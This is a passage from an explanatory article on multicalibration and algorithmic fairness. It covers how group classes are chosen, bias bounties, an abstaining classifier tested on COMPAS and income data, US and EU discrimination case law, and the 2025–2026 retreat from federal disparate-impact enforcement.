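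A designer can account for both history and accuracy by setting different error tolerances for different groups. The correction algorithm is still guaranteed to stop if each group has its own tolerance α, as long as the limit on the number of corrections is based on the smallest α. A lender could allow an error of 0.02 for groups with a history of exclusion and 0.1 for all others. The lender would again need an official list of groups, but would use it in addition to the wider search.

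### Who draws up the class

The choice of group class determines who gets protection, even though it looks like a technical step. A minimum group size of 0.5%, a limit of four conditions or a tree depth of two can each exclude a minority without anyone arguing for its exclusion. A company could also keep changing the class until its model passes, for example by leaving out the steady renters. The word "multicalibrated" therefore means little unless the company also publishes the class, the tolerance and the outcome.

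In practice, the classes can be small. O'Neill and Costello (2026) note in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* that the experiments with one leading method used at most three attributes, which gave about 14 to 28 groups.

One proposed answer is to choose attributes instead of groups and let the algorithm search for the groups, as Meta's MCGrad does. This prevents a company from leaving out a combination of attributes because nobody thought of it, and outsiders can check a list of 50 attributes more easily than a list of a million groups. But someone still decides which attributes to record and how far the search may go.

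Another answer is to let outsiders name a neglected group. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes paying people who submit a group and a model that predicts better for it than the current one. If the improvement holds up on held-out data, the system uses the new model for that group and the old one for everyone else. If this makes predictions worse for a previously accepted group, the system returns that group's members to the earlier model that served them better. Apart from sampling error, accepting a new group therefore doesn't leave any earlier group with worse predictions.

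The number of accepted submissions is limited for the same reason that the correction algorithm stops. If each must lower the overall error rate by at least 0.01, there can be at most 100. This rule makes it hard to help small groups, because even perfect predictions for a group that makes up 1% of the population can lower the overall error rate by at most 0.01. The organizer needs some threshold to avoid rewarding chance patterns, and setting it again means choosing which groups are too small to count.

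Twitter ran a simpler bounty contest in 2021 and paid $3,500 to a winner who showed that its image-cropping model favoured faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. Outsiders could test that model with their own pictures, but a lender can't publish its applicants' files, and people with wrong scores may not know it or have the skills to prove it. Bounties work best where advocacy groups or researchers can get safe access to the data.

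O'Neill and Costello propose a third answer: protect every group that the attributes can define, and make no prediction where the evidence rules out both "yes" and "no". In the COMPAS data, for example, 126 men share the same record, including a misdemeanour battery charge and one to five prior offences, and 45% of them reoffended. Their classifier must treat all 126 the same way, so it abstains, because predicting "no" would be wrong for 45% of them and "yes" for 55%. Three standard models predicted that none of the 126 would reoffend.

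| Dataset | People | No prediction | Cells without a prediction | Average size of those cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45,222 | 50.4% | 63 | 362 |
| COMPAS | 5,388 | 9.6% | 7 | 74 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 11.3% | 32 | 160 |

The classifier never contradicts the evidence for any group, by the test that O'Neill and Costello use, and it is more accurate than the standard models. But the accuracy comparison covers only the people for whom the classifier makes a prediction, and it uses data the classifier had already seen. On the income data, the researchers had to lower the test's significance level to one in ten million before any set of predictions could pass, so only overwhelming evidence counts as a contradiction. The classifier has to abstain because it must answer yes or no, whereas a score of 0.45 would be perfectly calibrated for the 126 men.

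The classifier also abstains mainly on common records, because ruling out both answers takes many people with the same record. In the income data, 37% of non-white people share their exact record with at most 25 people, compared with 9% of white people. For such rare records, the classifier bases its prediction on the broader groups the person belongs to. It therefore makes predictions about people for whom it has little evidence, while abstaining on many for whom it has plenty. Somebody else then has to decide the cases without a prediction, perhaps a judge or loan officer whose decisions nobody audits.

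People still have to choose the class under each of these answers. Bounties come closest to sharing that choice with the people affected, provided those people can get the data.

### Combinations and subgroups in law

Discrimination law starts from a list of protected characteristics. For US employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that treating a listed group fairly on average is not always a defence. Connecticut required employees to pass a written test to be considered for permanent promotion to supervisor. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that this "bottom line" showed it had not discriminated.

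The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Title VII protects individuals, so promoting some Black employees did not make up for a test that excluded others. Multicalibration follows similar reasoning, in that a correct average for a community does not excuse wrong scores for some of its members. But the excluded employees could sue because the test affected Black candidates as a group, and *Teal* gives no claim to a subgroup unconnected with a characteristic listed in Title VII.

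If there is a connection, the rest of the subgroup's definition can be almost anything. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company hired mostly women for a job but refused mothers of preschool children, while it accepted fathers. The Supreme Court held that Title VII does not permit one hiring policy for women with preschool children and another for men with preschool children. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), which involved a combination of two listed characteristics, a federal appeals court held that discrimination against Black women can exist even if the employer treats Black men and white women fairly. Other courts have been more hesitant, partly because they feared endless combinations, as the court did in the General Motors case.

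The Court of Justice of the European Union took a narrower view in *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016). A pension scheme paid survivors' benefits only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Parris was gay and had passed that age before Ireland recognized civil partnerships, so he could never have met the condition. The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation and none by age, and held that the two grounds combined could not amount to discrimination if neither did alone. An audit that checks one attribute at a time likewise misses discrimination that appears only when attributes are combined. A 2023 EU directive on equal pay recognizes discrimination on a combination of grounds, but only where sex is one of them and only for pay.

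The lender's 200 good risks have no discrimination claim in either system if their only common traits are savings and steady work. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), Wachter argues that the law should protect groups that algorithms create, such as dog owners or sad teenagers, because people can't see or control how the algorithm sorts them. Current law mostly helps such groups indirectly. Lenders in the United States must give reasons for a refusal, credit bureaus must take reasonable steps to keep their reports accurate, and EU data protection law limits fully automated decisions. These rules can reveal an error in a file, but they don't require scores to be accurate for every detectable group.

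### Using race or sex to correct a score

A correction such as "add 0.1 for Black women with a score of 0.3" uses race and sex directly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues see a legal advantage in treating these attributes like any others, but many laws forbid using them at all, even to make predictions more accurate. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), an employer charged women almost 15% more than men for the same monthly pension because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court found that this violated Title VII, even though the statistics were correct. In 1991, Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A multicalibrated hiring score with corrections for race would probably violate that ban. US consumer credit rules also bar lenders from using race or sex to judge creditworthiness.

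In other areas, accuracy can justify the use of sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of sex in COMPAS scores because men and women reoffend at different rates. EU law also differs by sector. In 2011, the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics supported the difference.

Using these attributes in an audit is easier to defend than using them in a score. The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and under strict safeguards. A lender could use race only to find errors and then correct them with rules based on other attributes, which works if those attributes explain the errors. If Black and white applicants with identical records repay at different rates,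 no rule that ignores race can make the scores right for both. For American employers, changing a selection method because of its racial results can itself count as racial discrimination.

### American enforcement in 2026

US law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without good reason. Under Title VII, once a worker shows such an impact, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and necessary. The worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. Searching for groups with wrong scores could help reveal an impact and could also produce such an alternative, a model that is just as accurate but does less harm.

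The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* reports. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Disparate Impact Liability* (2025). Between December 2025 and July 2026, the departments of Justice, Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor removed disparate impact from their rules for programmes that receive federal money, according to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026).

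In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also ended the use of disparate impact in lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate impact too, but without a formal rule (American Banker, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The housing department has proposed to rescind its own disparate impact rule and leave the question to the courts (Spencer Fane, *HUD Moves to Dismantle Its Disparate Impact Framework*).

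The government's main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. A Justice Department opinion of June 2026 relied on this argument to conclude that the EEOC's guidelines are unlawful (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026). The EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The argument is strongest against requirements of equal selection rates, such as subgroup parity, and weaker against multicalibration, which an employer can satisfy while selecting groups at very different rates.

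However, no agency can repeal Title VII. National Law Review points out that workers can still sue employers for disparate impact, that courts don't have to accept the Justice Department's opinion, and that many states have their own laws. In lending, American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules.

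The new policy may also discourage companies from looking for neglected groups. The departments that dropped disparate impact kept the right to use unequal results as evidence of intentional discrimination. *National Law Review* therefore advises employers to have lawyers direct any workforce analysis, so that they can keep unfavourable results out of court. The risk of finding such a result is small for an employer that checks two sexes and five races, but a search of thousands of combinations will almost certainly find some, which gives the employer a strong reason to keep them secret or not to search at all.
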